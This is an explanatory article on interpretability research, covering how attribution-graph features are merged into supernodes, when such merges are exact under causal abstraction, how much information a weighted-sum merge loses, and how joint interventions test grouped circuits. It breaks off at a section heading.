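# Measuring what is lost when neural network circuit components are merged into groups

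## What does merging circuit components mean, and where can information be lost?

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a neural network arrives at a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms people can follow. A researcher starts from one output of a language model, works backwards to the internal units that contributed to it, and draws the result as a graph. The graph usually has far too many nodes to read, so the researcher merges them into a handful of named groups and uses the groups to explain the model. The merged graph may predict the network's behaviour less well than the original. To measure that loss, one has to know how merging changes the numbers in the graph and which other steps between the network and the diagram add errors.

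### From a network to a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between token positions and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) use many neurons to process the information at each position. A component is any unit that a researcher treats as a node, whether a neuron, an attention head, or one of the learned features described below. A circuit is the part of the network's computation that accounts for a given behaviour.

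Single neurons make awkward components because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead uses a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder has a very large number of units, called features, and training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a place or a kind of request. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, 2026) found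 that plain MLP neurons give equally sparse circuits, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

Putting the features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version of it, which keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors of the original run fixed and adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. With these corrections the output on that prompt matches the original exactly, and the direct effects of features on one another become linear. That makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

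A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether the feature is active.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, counting influence along all paths. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the network. To test it with an intervention, researchers set some components to chosen values, run the rest of the network, and check whether the effects match the graph.

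### Why researchers form supernodes

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this answer to several features related to Texas, several related to capitals, and others that mainly make a particular output more likely. They merged these features by hand into groups, called supernodes, such as "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin", and "capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The effects of intervening on whole groups broadly agreed with this diagram.

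Such a diagram is only possible with merging, because a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, as Ameisen and colleagues report. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt usually has 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The paper's graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features, and its algorithm places 458 of them in eight supernodes. A human-made version of the same graph places 21 features in five supernodes. Grouping features by hand takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), so several teams have tried to automate it.

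Size is one reason to merge features. Another is that several features often do the same job on a given prompt. One of Anthropic's examples asks a model to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so keeping them separate wouldn't help the reader understand how the model finds the acronym. Transcoders also tend to split concepts more finely than people want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so a better transcoder may leave more fragments to merge.

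The criteria for a good group are less settled. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens, or had similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to make about the mechanism. They generally prefer that the members of a supernode promote each other and that their effects on later nodes have the same sign. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

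The preference about signs rules out some groups that otherwise look reasonable. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late feature that, like the "say Austin" features, is active where "Austin" is the likely next token, but that makes "Austin" *less* likely. It fits the group by context, but its effect is the opposite, so adding its activation to the others' would give a misleading total. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, often saw features with similar inputs and opposite effects on the output, and measured this as the share of pairs within a group whose contributions to the output all have opposite signs. When they split the features for a set of state-capital prompts into 64 groups, the share was 10.3% with k-means, a standard clustering method, and 0.0% with ADAG's method. They also require that members play similar roles and that no single group contain most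 of the graph. All three requirements are sensible, but they are computed from attributions, so a grouping could satisfy them and still give wrong predictions under intervention.

### Dropping, bundling and blurring

"Merging" covers more than one operation, and only some of them cost anything. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one. A causal model, in their sense, is a set of variables together with a rule for each that computes its value from the others. They prove that any simplification that assigns groups of detailed variables to simpler ones breaks down into three operations:

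- *Marginalization* drops some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- *Variable merge* treats several variables as one, whose value is the whole tuple of their values.
- *Value merge* treats different values of a variable as the same.

Their worked example is a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three intermediate units:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = x₁ + x₂,

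and its output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For inputs 5 and 3 the units have the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Marginalization drops Y₃, so that Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂). Variable merge bundles Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, Y\*, and the arithmetic stays as it was. Value merge then reduces the pair to a yes or no: Y\* is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and 0 otherwise. The output rule becomes Z = Y\*·x₁ + (1 − Y\*)·x₂. In words: if the first number is at least as large, output it, and if not, output the second.

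The simplified model is a much better explanation than the original network, and it gives the right output for every input. But it contains less information. Inputs (5, 3) and (9, 3) both give Y\* = 1, although Y₁ is 2 for the first pair and 6 for the second. If someone sets Y₁ to 7 in the original network with inputs 5 and 3, the output changes to 7.5. On those inputs, the simplified model can only output 5 or 3, whatever the value of Y\*.

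Bundling components into a single node loses no information. Take a group of three features with activations 2, 5 and 1. Variable merge replaces them with a single node whose value is (2, 5, 1). The node's possible values are exactly the possible joint settings of its members, so the members' values can always be recovered. Geiger and colleagues prove that a one-to-one translation between models is exact, meaning that every intervention on the translated model has a counterpart on the original with the same result. However, an intervention on the merged node has to supply all three numbers, so setting the second feature to zero and letting the other two respond can no longer be expressed as setting a single node.

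In practice, a supernode gets one summary value instead of a tuple of its members' values, because a tuple of forty numbers would be no easier to read than forty separate features. When Ameisen and colleagues plot the effect of an intervention on a supernode, they show the total activation of its members as a fraction of the original total. Under that summary, (2, 5, 1) and (0, 0, 8) are the same state, because both add up to 8. Replacing the members' values with one summary value is a value merge, and it is the step at which a group loses detail about its members.

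Discarding detail can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "Crimson made it peck" is a poor explanation because it suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target. Merging the shades into "red" fixes this problem, but the same merge would make the explanation wrong if the bird pecked only at crimson.

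A value merge can also leave some variables undetermined. In another of their examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2, so Y must be 2 when X is 0 and 3 when X is 1. If the two values of X are merged into one, the simplified model allows Y to be either 2 or 3 and doesn't determine which. So a value merge is harmless when the differences it erases don't affect anything downstream, but this condition has to be stated more exactly before anyone can test it.

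### Four sources of error behind one score

A finished supernode diagram can misrepresent the network for reasons unrelated to the grouping. Errors can enter at four places, and each requires a separate comparison.

The replacement model may differ from the network. Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder for an 18-layer research model, run without error correction, gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Error nodes correct the output on the prompt under study, but the two models may still respond differently to a perturbation. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the mismatch grew over later layers. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever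 I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match on "Aunt" that led the model to attend to it. Newer graphs built by the OpenMOSS group reduce this problem by including nodes for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now supports them and shows the Dallas prompt as an example. Comparing how the network and the full local replacement model respond to the same perturbation, before any pruning or grouping, isolates the error introduced by the replacement model.

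Pruning removes nodes that had some influence. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score (roughly, the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for) of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Pruning is also cruder than marginalization as Geiger and colleagues define it, because marginalization reconnects the causes of a dropped variable to its effects, while pruning deletes the node and counts its influence as unexplained. The relevant comparison for measuring what pruning loses is between the full graph and the pruned one.

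Merging discards differences among members, both in their values and in their edges. The merging error is the difference between what the merged graph predicts and what the separate components do under the same intervention. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two supernodes by adding up the edge weights from all members of the source and taking a weighted average over the members of the target. If two target members count equally, the merged edge is 0.4 whether one receives 0.8 and the other nothing, or each receives 0.4. The diagram shows the same arrow in both cases, although an intervention on the source would have very different effects on the target members.

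Finally, the label may misdescribe the group. One of the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt is active on text about law and government in Texas. "Texas" is a fair label when the task is naming the capital, because the legal side hardly matters, but it could mislead on a prompt about a Texas statute. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for "6 + 9" was for sums ending in 5, even though they could check each arithmetic feature on every two-digit sum. To score labels separately, Patel and colleagues gave a language model a supernode's description and ten pieces of text, and asked which five activate a member. It scored 81.8% on human-made groups and 54.7% on random ones, where guessing gives 50%. A high score is no evidence that the members act alike. One description of where features are active could fit both the "say Austin" features and the feature that suppresses "Austin",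 because they are active in the same places.

A single number for the whole diagram mixes these errors or misses some of them. Birardi and Paulo give their eight-group Dallas graph a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, against 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version. The replacement score is the share of influence from input tokens to output that flows through grouped features. Both scores depend on which features are in some group but not on how they are divided among the groups, so randomly shuffling the 458 features among the eight supernodes would change neither score. Intervention tests on the real network instead mix the errors together, because a wrong prediction could come from the transcoder, the pruning, the merge or the label, and the test alone does not identify the source.

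### What the 2025 work left unmeasured

Ameisen and colleagues write that manual grouping "likely loses information". They say that the coherence of their supernodes deserves evaluation, but they did not try to quantify it and ask readers to judge the groupings for themselves. They also chose not to measure whether their simplified subgraphs suffice to explain the model's behaviour. They reasonably explain that the diagrams deliberately leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics, so a low score would partly reflect an editorial choice. They left to future work a more principled way of distilling the graphs and a measure of how much information is lost, and of what kind.

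Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues both ran interventions on supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groupings before looking at the results, which guards against choosing groups to fit those results. But the tests were coarse, because they typically changed all members of a group at once and checked the direction of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A group whose members behave quite differently could pass such tests. The method has since spread beyond Anthropic, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode as well.

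## When does a merged node behave exactly like its members?

A merged node behaves exactly like its members if intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. Suppose a researcher sets the members of a group to chosen values. The researcher can either run the network and then compute the summary values of everything downstream, or compute the group's summary value, set the merged node to it, and run the merged graph. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes from the detailed model to the simple one, and both must give the same result.

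In symbols, let L be the detailed model and H the merged one. Write L(i) for the values that all the components of L take under an intervention i. A function τ (tau) translates the values in L into values in H, and a function ω (omega) translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The merged graph is exact if

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a translation. When this equation holds, the two routes are said to commute.

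### Constructive abstraction

For merged circuits, the relevant version of this idea is constructive abstraction, a term from Beckers and Halpern. It requires a partition of the components into non-overlapping cells, and a map for each cell that turns the joint state of its members into a summary value. Each merged node has one cell, and a spare cell holds any components that the merged graph drops. Geiger and colleagues show that the partition and maps determine both τ and ω. τ translates a state by applying each cell's map. ω translates an intervention that sets every member of a cell into one that sets the merged node to the summary of those values. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation above holds for this τ and ω. A supernode diagram also has a partition and maps, in the form of a list of members for each group and a summary such as their total activation.

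Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The merged model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the proposal passes. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that this is a constructive abstraction. It works because every yes vote counts once, so if 20 people in a group vote yes, it doesn't matter which 20.

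Setting one person's vote does not fix the group's total, which still depends on the other 32 people. ω does not translate such an intervention, so an exact merge implies nothing about its effect.

How strict the equation is also depends on which interventions it covers. Beckers and Halpern show that with no interventions and a single input, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar problem with probabilities. If the equation has to hold for only a few distributions, a translation can shuffle values that happen to be equally likely and still satisfy it, although the shuffled version has no causal meaning.

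### Same summary, same effect

Now take two joint states of a group that have the same summary value. ω translates them into the same intervention on H, and H gives one answer. The detailed model must therefore give the same summarised result for both states, or H will be wrong about at least one of them. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. If f computes every component's next value from a full state v of the network, the condition is

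if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁)) = τ(f(v₂)),

whatever the inputs from outside the model. If it holds, finding the merged node's rule is easy: pick any joint state with the given summary value and see what it does.

Total cholesterol fails this condition. It is the sum of HDL cholesterol, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which raises it, so two people with the same total can have quite different risks. Experiments had seemed to show that higher total cholesterol both increases and decreases the risk. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024), Rubenstein and colleagues used this puzzle as their motivating example when they formalised exact transformations between causal models in 2017. Summing the "say Austin" features and the feature that suppresses "Austin" would fail for the same reason.

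Xia and Bareinboim point out that the condition is hard to verify in most sciences because nobody has the true detailed model. But Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can test it directly in neural networks, because they can measure and set every unit precisely.

### A running example with two members

A group with two members is enough to show how a merge fails. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the output be y = 3a + b. The merged node keeps their sum, S = a + b, and the merged graph predicts that the output is 2S. There are four possible settings:

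| a | b | S = a + b | Actual output y | Predicted output 2S | Prediction minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The merged graph is exact when the two members agree and wrong by 1 when they differ. No rule for predicting the output from S can keep both errors below 1 in the mixed settings, because both have S = 1 and so get the same prediction, while their actual outputs are 3 and 1. In terms of the voters, a has three votes and b has one, so the number of people who voted yes no longer determines the result.

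Predicting 2 for S = 1, the average of 3 and 1, also assumes that the two mixed settings are equally common. If (1,0) were four times as common as (0,1), the average output at S = 1 would be 2.6. Xia and Bareinboim build their theory of imperfect merges on this observation, and treat setting a merged node as a random draw from the joint states that share its value. In their example, two cheap insurance plans get claims approved 90% and 10% of the time. One insurer mostly sells the first plan and another mostly sells the second. From their figures, a "cheap plan" leads to approval 74% of the time at the first insurer and 26% at the second. The merged category therefore gives consistent predictions only if the mix of plans is known.

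If the merged node keeps T = 3a + b instead of S, the error in the output y disappears in all four settings, because T is exactly the quantity that y depends on.

However, a component in a real network usually affects many later components. Suppose there is a second output, z = a + 3b. The weight on a is three times the weight on b in y, but only a third of it in z. If the merged node keeps one weighted sum, pa + qb, and each output is a fixed multiple of it, then p must be three times q for y to be right, and q must be three times p for z to be right. Both conditions hold only if p and q are zero, so no single weighted sum can produce both outputs.

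The plain sum becomes exact again if one merges the outputs too, because y + z = 4a + 4b = 4S. Beckers and Halpern discuss the general case, in which every source has the same total outgoing weight, so the average of the sources exactly predicts the average of the targets. Whether a merge is exact therefore depends on how finely one measures its effects, and merging nodes downstream can hide an error upstream. The sum is enough for someone who only needs y + z, but a researcher who wants to know what happens to y still gets the wrong answer in the mixed settings.

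### When one weighted sum is enough

The same reasoning works for groups of any size, as long as their effects are linear. On a single prompt, the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues meet this condition, up to the threshold that decides whether a downstream feature is active.

Put the members' activations in a column x, and their outgoing connection strengths in a matrix W with one row for each downstream target and one column for each member. The group's direct contribution to its targets is then Wx. In the running example with both outputs,

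W = [3 1; 1 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. A merged node with one weighted sum keeps the number v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …, and passes it to each target with some strength. If u is the column of those strengths, the merged graph predicts u(v·x), which is the same as (uv′)x, where v′ is v written as a row. This equals Wx for every x only if W = uv′. A non-zero matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single column.

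Every member must affect the downstream targets in the same proportions, although some members may have stronger effects than others. The columns in the example, (3, 1) and (1, 3), are not multiples of each other, so W has rank two. With only the output y, W is the single row [3 1]. A non-zero matrix with one row always has rank one, so keeping 3a + b was enough.

For supernodes, the total activation of the members is an exact summary only if their columns of W are identical. If the columns are proportional but differ in size, there is still an exact summary, but it has to weight each member's activation by the size of its column. W also depends on the prompt, because the connection strengths include the attention patterns, which are fixed at their values for that prompt. A group can therefore satisfy the condition on one prompt and fail it on another.

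Effects with matching signs aren't necessarily rank one. Both a and b have positive effects on both outputs, but a node that merges them doesn't behave exactly like its members. Even two features with exactly opposite effects could share a node without loss, provided that the summary subtracted one from the other. Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to keep features with opposite effects apart, which rules out the groups for which a plain total is most misleading but doesn't show that the remaining groups are exact.

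The similarity measure inside ADAG comes closer to the rank-one condition. For each prompt, it compares two features' contributions to the output logits using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of contributions are in the same proportions. If the cosine similarity is 1 for every pair in a group, the group's matrix of effects on those logits has rank one. For a and b it is only 0.6. ADAG combines this score with a similar one for the features' inputs and averages the result over prompts, so the combined score can't test whether a merge is exact, but the output comparison alone could.

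Researchers can reject some merges without knowing any of the weights. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) proves a condition that exact merges must meet in linear causal models with linear summaries. If one merged node has an arrow to another, every component that counts towards the first node's summary must have a path to some component of the second that doesn't pass through any other merged component. This assumes that effects along different paths don't cancel out. So if one "Texas" feature affects the "say Austin" group and another has no path to it, merging the two features cannot be exact. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an exact merge, since a and b both affect y and their plain sum still fails.

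### How much a single weighted sum loses

Few real groups will satisfy the rank-one condition exactly, so it is useful to know the smallest error a single weighted sum can achieve. In work on compressing language models, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, replace a large weight matrix with one of lower rank and prove how much the best replacement loses. Merging a group into one weighted sum is the rank-one case, so their result gives this smallest error.

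The derivation takes three steps. First, write the merged graph's matrix as M = uv′, so that its error for activations x is (W − M)x. Second, average the squared length of this error over the activations that actually occur. The result depends on the activations only through the second-moment matrix C = E[xx′], whose entries are the average products of pairs of activations:

E|(W − M)x|² = ‖(W − M)C^½‖².

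Here C^½ is the matrix square root of C, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The third step is to choose the rank-one M that minimizes this quantity, which means finding the best rank-one approximation to WC^½.

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the answer in terms of singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. If the singular values of WC^½ are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the best approximation keeps the first direction and loses the rest:

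smallest mean squared error = σ₂² + σ₃² + …

The mean squared size of the group's whole contribution is σ₁² + σ₂² + …, so dividing the loss by this sum gives the share that the merge loses. If W has rank one, every singular value after the first is zero, so the loss is zero.

For the outputs y and z, if the members usually agree, with (0,0) and (1,1) each occurring 45% of the time and the two mixed settings 5% each, then C has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere. The squared singular values of WC^½ are 15.2 and 0.2, so the lost share is 0.2/15.4, or about 1.3%. If all four settings are equally likely, the off-diagonal entries fall to 0.25, the squared singular values are 12 and 1, and the lost share is 1/13, or about 7.7%.

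In this example, the best weighted sum is proportional to the plain sum, and the best prediction for both outputs is 2S. Each output is wrong by 1 in the mixed settings, so the squared errors add up to 2. The mixed settings occur 10% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, which gives the mean squared errors of 0.2 and 1.

The network is the same in both cases, but changing the inputs makes the loss about six times as large. Any figure for the loss must therefore be reported with the set of inputs used to measure it. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) makes a related point about compression, where engineers usually estimate the activations from one fixed set of calibration text and apply the result to every input. Ignoring the activations and approximating W alone does not solve the problem. The singular values of W are 4 and 2, which would suggest a loss of 20%, far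 more than in either case above.

A small average loss can have a large effect on particular inputs. Suppose a later feature becomes active only when y is above 2.5. The setting (1,0) gives 3 and activates the feature, but the merged graph predicts 2, which would leave it inactive. Abbasi and colleagues similarly argue that a small error in a layer's output doesn't show how much a model's performance will change. They therefore also use gradients to estimate how each lost direction affects the model's loss.

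### Two trivial ways to pass

A merge can have no error and still be useless. T = 3a + b, which looked like a good summary for y alone, takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, one for each joint state of a and b. T therefore determines both a and b, and a table with four rows is enough to find z from it. T fails for z only because the merged graph has to multiply it by a constant. Without that restriction, a single number can encode much larger groups. If three features have whole-number activations below 10, for example, the number 251 records activations of 2, 5 and 1. The merged graph has one node instead of three, but predicting anything from that node requires unpacking the number and redoing the original computation.

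*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible translation can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network. In its experiments, networks with random weights got nearly perfect scores on tests that swap internal states between inputs. The paper suggests using linear translations where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity. For merged circuits, restricting the translation to a total or a weighted sum is sensible, because attribution graphs are already linear and a reader can understand what such a node holds.

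At the opposite extreme, a and b are equal on every input. Only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, so 2S predicts both outputs correctly every time. The loss formula also gives zero, although W still has rank two. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) uses this kind of redundancy to shrink networks. Neurons with the same activation function, bias and total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer always have equal values, so merging them leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, even if their outgoing weights differ. But if someone sets a to 1 and b to 0 by hand in the example above, the output y is 3 and the merged graph predicts 2.

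This error can reasonably be ignored if no input produces the setting where it occurs and the aim is to explain behaviour on ordinary inputs. Lorenz and Tull define a weaker kind of abstraction that fits this aim, requiring the two routes to agree only for group states that some input produces. But researchers know only that the members moved together on the inputs they tried. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example were active together on one prompt, but they respond to the word in different cases and contexts, so another prompt could easily activate one without the others. Researchers also separate members deliberately whenever they switch off a single feature to see what it does.

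## Does changing a whole group at once have the effects the grouped graph predicts?

The usual causal test of a supernode is a joint intervention, which changes all its members at once. If "Texas" promotes "say Austin" in the grouped graph, then turning down every "Texas" feature should turn down the "say Austin" features and make the answer "Austin" less likely. The test takes little compute and is easy to understand, but a group can pass it for reasons that have little to do with whether its members belong together.

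### Running a joint intervention

Ameisen and colleagues use the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". To test the group of features that respond to "Digital", a researcher first lists its members. Each member is a feature at a particular token position, so a feature that is active on two words appears as two nodes, and the researcher may include one without the other. A joint intervention is a list of changes to these members. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library described by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), four numbers specify each change: the layer, the position, the feature's index and its new value. One of their examples sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3.

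Next, the researcher chooses the new values. Setting a feature to zero is called ablation. In the acronym tests, Ameisen and colleagues instead multiply each activation by −1. Other options are to multiply by a different factor or to substitute a value from another prompt. Zeroing a group removes its contribution, while flipping its sign removes the contribution and then subtracts it again, so a flip has twice the direct effect. In the running example, where y = 3a + b, if a and b both start at 1, zeroing them takes y from 4 to 0 and flipping them takes it to −4. A flip is also less natural, because transcoder features never have negative activations on a real input.

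The researcher then decides which layers the change applies to, runs the network, and compares the result with the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues look at the total activation of each other supernode and at the change in the output. Writing the prediction down as a number beforehand helps, because a group's activation can fall and still contradict a prediction that it would fall by 60%.

### Constrained and iterative patching

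The choice of layers matters because a cross-layer feature can write to the outputs of many MLP layers. Strengthening such a feature by adding its contribution at each of those layers while the network runs can count the feature twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the original network, layer 3 produced its 1 in response to layer 2's output. If a researcher adds 1 at layer 2, layer 3 adds 1 in response. If the researcher then adds 1 at layer 3 as well, the total is 3, although the feature's full contribution is 2. The excess can become large over many layers.

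Constrained patching avoids this by computing the new MLP outputs in advance. The researcher takes the outputs from the original run, adjusts them for the new feature values, and holds every MLP layer in a chosen range at the adjusted values. MLPs can respond to the change only after the last layer in that range. In the example, layer 3 can no longer react to layer 2, so the total is 2.

However, constrained patching also blocks genuine effects of the change. If a researcher changes a feature in layer 1 and holds the MLP outputs fixed through layer 5, features in layer 3 will change, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 will overwrite at least some of the effects of those changes. Extending the range to the end of the network would fix every MLP output and leave nothing to test.

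Ameisen and colleagues use this limitation to predict the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features in the acronym graph. These features mostly act on the output through later groups, such as "say \_A" and "say DAG", in layer 13 and beyond. The effect should therefore level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range prevents those later groups from responding. Varying the end of the range tests where in the network a group has its effect, as well as whether it matters.

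Iterative patching, the alternative to constrained patching, recalculates the features at each layer within the range, so it includes the reactions that constrained patching blocks. However, it repeatedly translates between the network's activations and the transcoder's features, and the errors from each translation can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because the change is more precise. Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default, but also offers constrained patching and a version that measures only direct effects. Two researchers who set the same features to the same values can therefore get different results, so anyone reporting a joint intervention should name the method and the range of layers.

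### The edge between two supernodes

The prediction comes from the edges of the merged graph. For a source group s and a target group t, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge as

E(s→t) = Σⱼ fⱼ (Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ) / Σⱼ fⱼ,

where i runs over the members of the source, j runs over the members of the target, and Aⱼᵢ is the weight of the edge from i to j. They call the weight fⱼ "frac\_external". The name suggests that it is the share of j's input that comes from outside j's own supernode, and the example below relies on that interpretation. They write A′ where the formula above has A, which may mean that they rescale the edge weights first. Their diagrams include negative edges between groups, so the weights presumably keep their signs.

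Suppose the target group has two members, P and Q. P receives 0.6 and 0.2 from the two members of the source, and nothing from Q, so its weight is 1. Q receives only 0.1 from each source member and another 0.6 from P. A quarter of its input comes from outside the group, so its weight is 0.25. The merged edge is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.68.

An unweighted average would be 0.5. Zeroing the source shows why the weighting makes sense. P loses its entire input of 0.8 and switches off. Q loses 0.2 directly and the 0.6 it was getting from P, so it also loses 0.8. The weighted edge is closer to 0.8 than the unweighted average is, because it gives less importance to a feature that mostly repeats another member of its group. This suits supernodes whose members promote each other, the kind Ameisen and colleagues prefer.

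Averaging can hide effects with opposite signs. If P receives +0.8 from the source and Q receives −0.8, with equal weights, the merged edge is zero and the graph predicts no effect. Zeroing the source lowers P and raises Q. If the two changes are equal in size, the group's total activation stays the same, so the test also finds no effect, although both features have changed. Recording each target member separately would reveal the problem.

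Contributions with opposite signs also cancel within the source group. If one source member contributes +0.8 to a target and the other contributes −0.8, the merged edge is again zero. Removing both members leaves the target's direct input unchanged, as the grouped graph predicts, but removing only one changes it by 0.8.

The same thing can happen when a graph merges a single feature across positions. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model. An image feature can be active at many of the 1,024 positions in a picture, so they add up its contributions over all positions, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold. They note that the sum can hide cancellations between positions. ADAG partly protects against cancellation when grouping different features. When Arora and colleagues compare two features on a prompt, they replace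 any negative similarity with zero and take the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. The harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero, so two features with opposite effects on the output have a combined similarity of zero on that prompt, even if their inputs are similar.

### Effects that the test guarantees

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in both their graphs and their interventions. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, which is also how they calculated the edge. They point out that interventions are therefore almost certain to confirm direct effects, and completely certain to if the range of layers ends where the target feature reads its input. If A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a token more likely, then suppressing A will lower B because of how the intervention is set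 up, so only the effects on C and the token test the graph's account of the network.

For merged groups, there is a further guarantee. If a researcher multiplies every member's activation by k, the group's direct contribution to any later feature is also multiplied by k:

k·a₁w₁ + k·a₂w₂ = k(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂).

This is true of any set of features, including a random one. The members don't need to have similar weights, because the intervention never changes the proportions between them. In the running example, a prompt with a = 1 and b = 0 produces an edge of 3 from the group to y, and scaling the group by k gives 3k, as that edge predicts. The merging error appears only if someone uses one rule for several different mixtures of a and b, such as predicting 2S for all of them.

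Changing a whole group can still reveal a bad merge later in the graph. Suppose that a and b both depend on an earlier group, and that suppressing that group switches off b but leaves a on. The sum S falls from 2 to 1, so the merged graph predicts y = 2, but y is 3. This joint intervention tests whether a and b belong together, but it is a much weaker test of the earlier group's own members, because the researcher changed them all in proportion.

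Testing a group jointly with attention held fixed can also make the group seem to have little effect on a choice it helps to determine. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. They found three features that are active on the option that seems correct. Activating these features on option C makes the model answer "C", but if the attention patterns are held fixed, the model keeps its original answer. Running the intervention once with attention fixed and once with it free would show how much of a group's effect depends on attention.

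### The acronym and Michael Jordan tests

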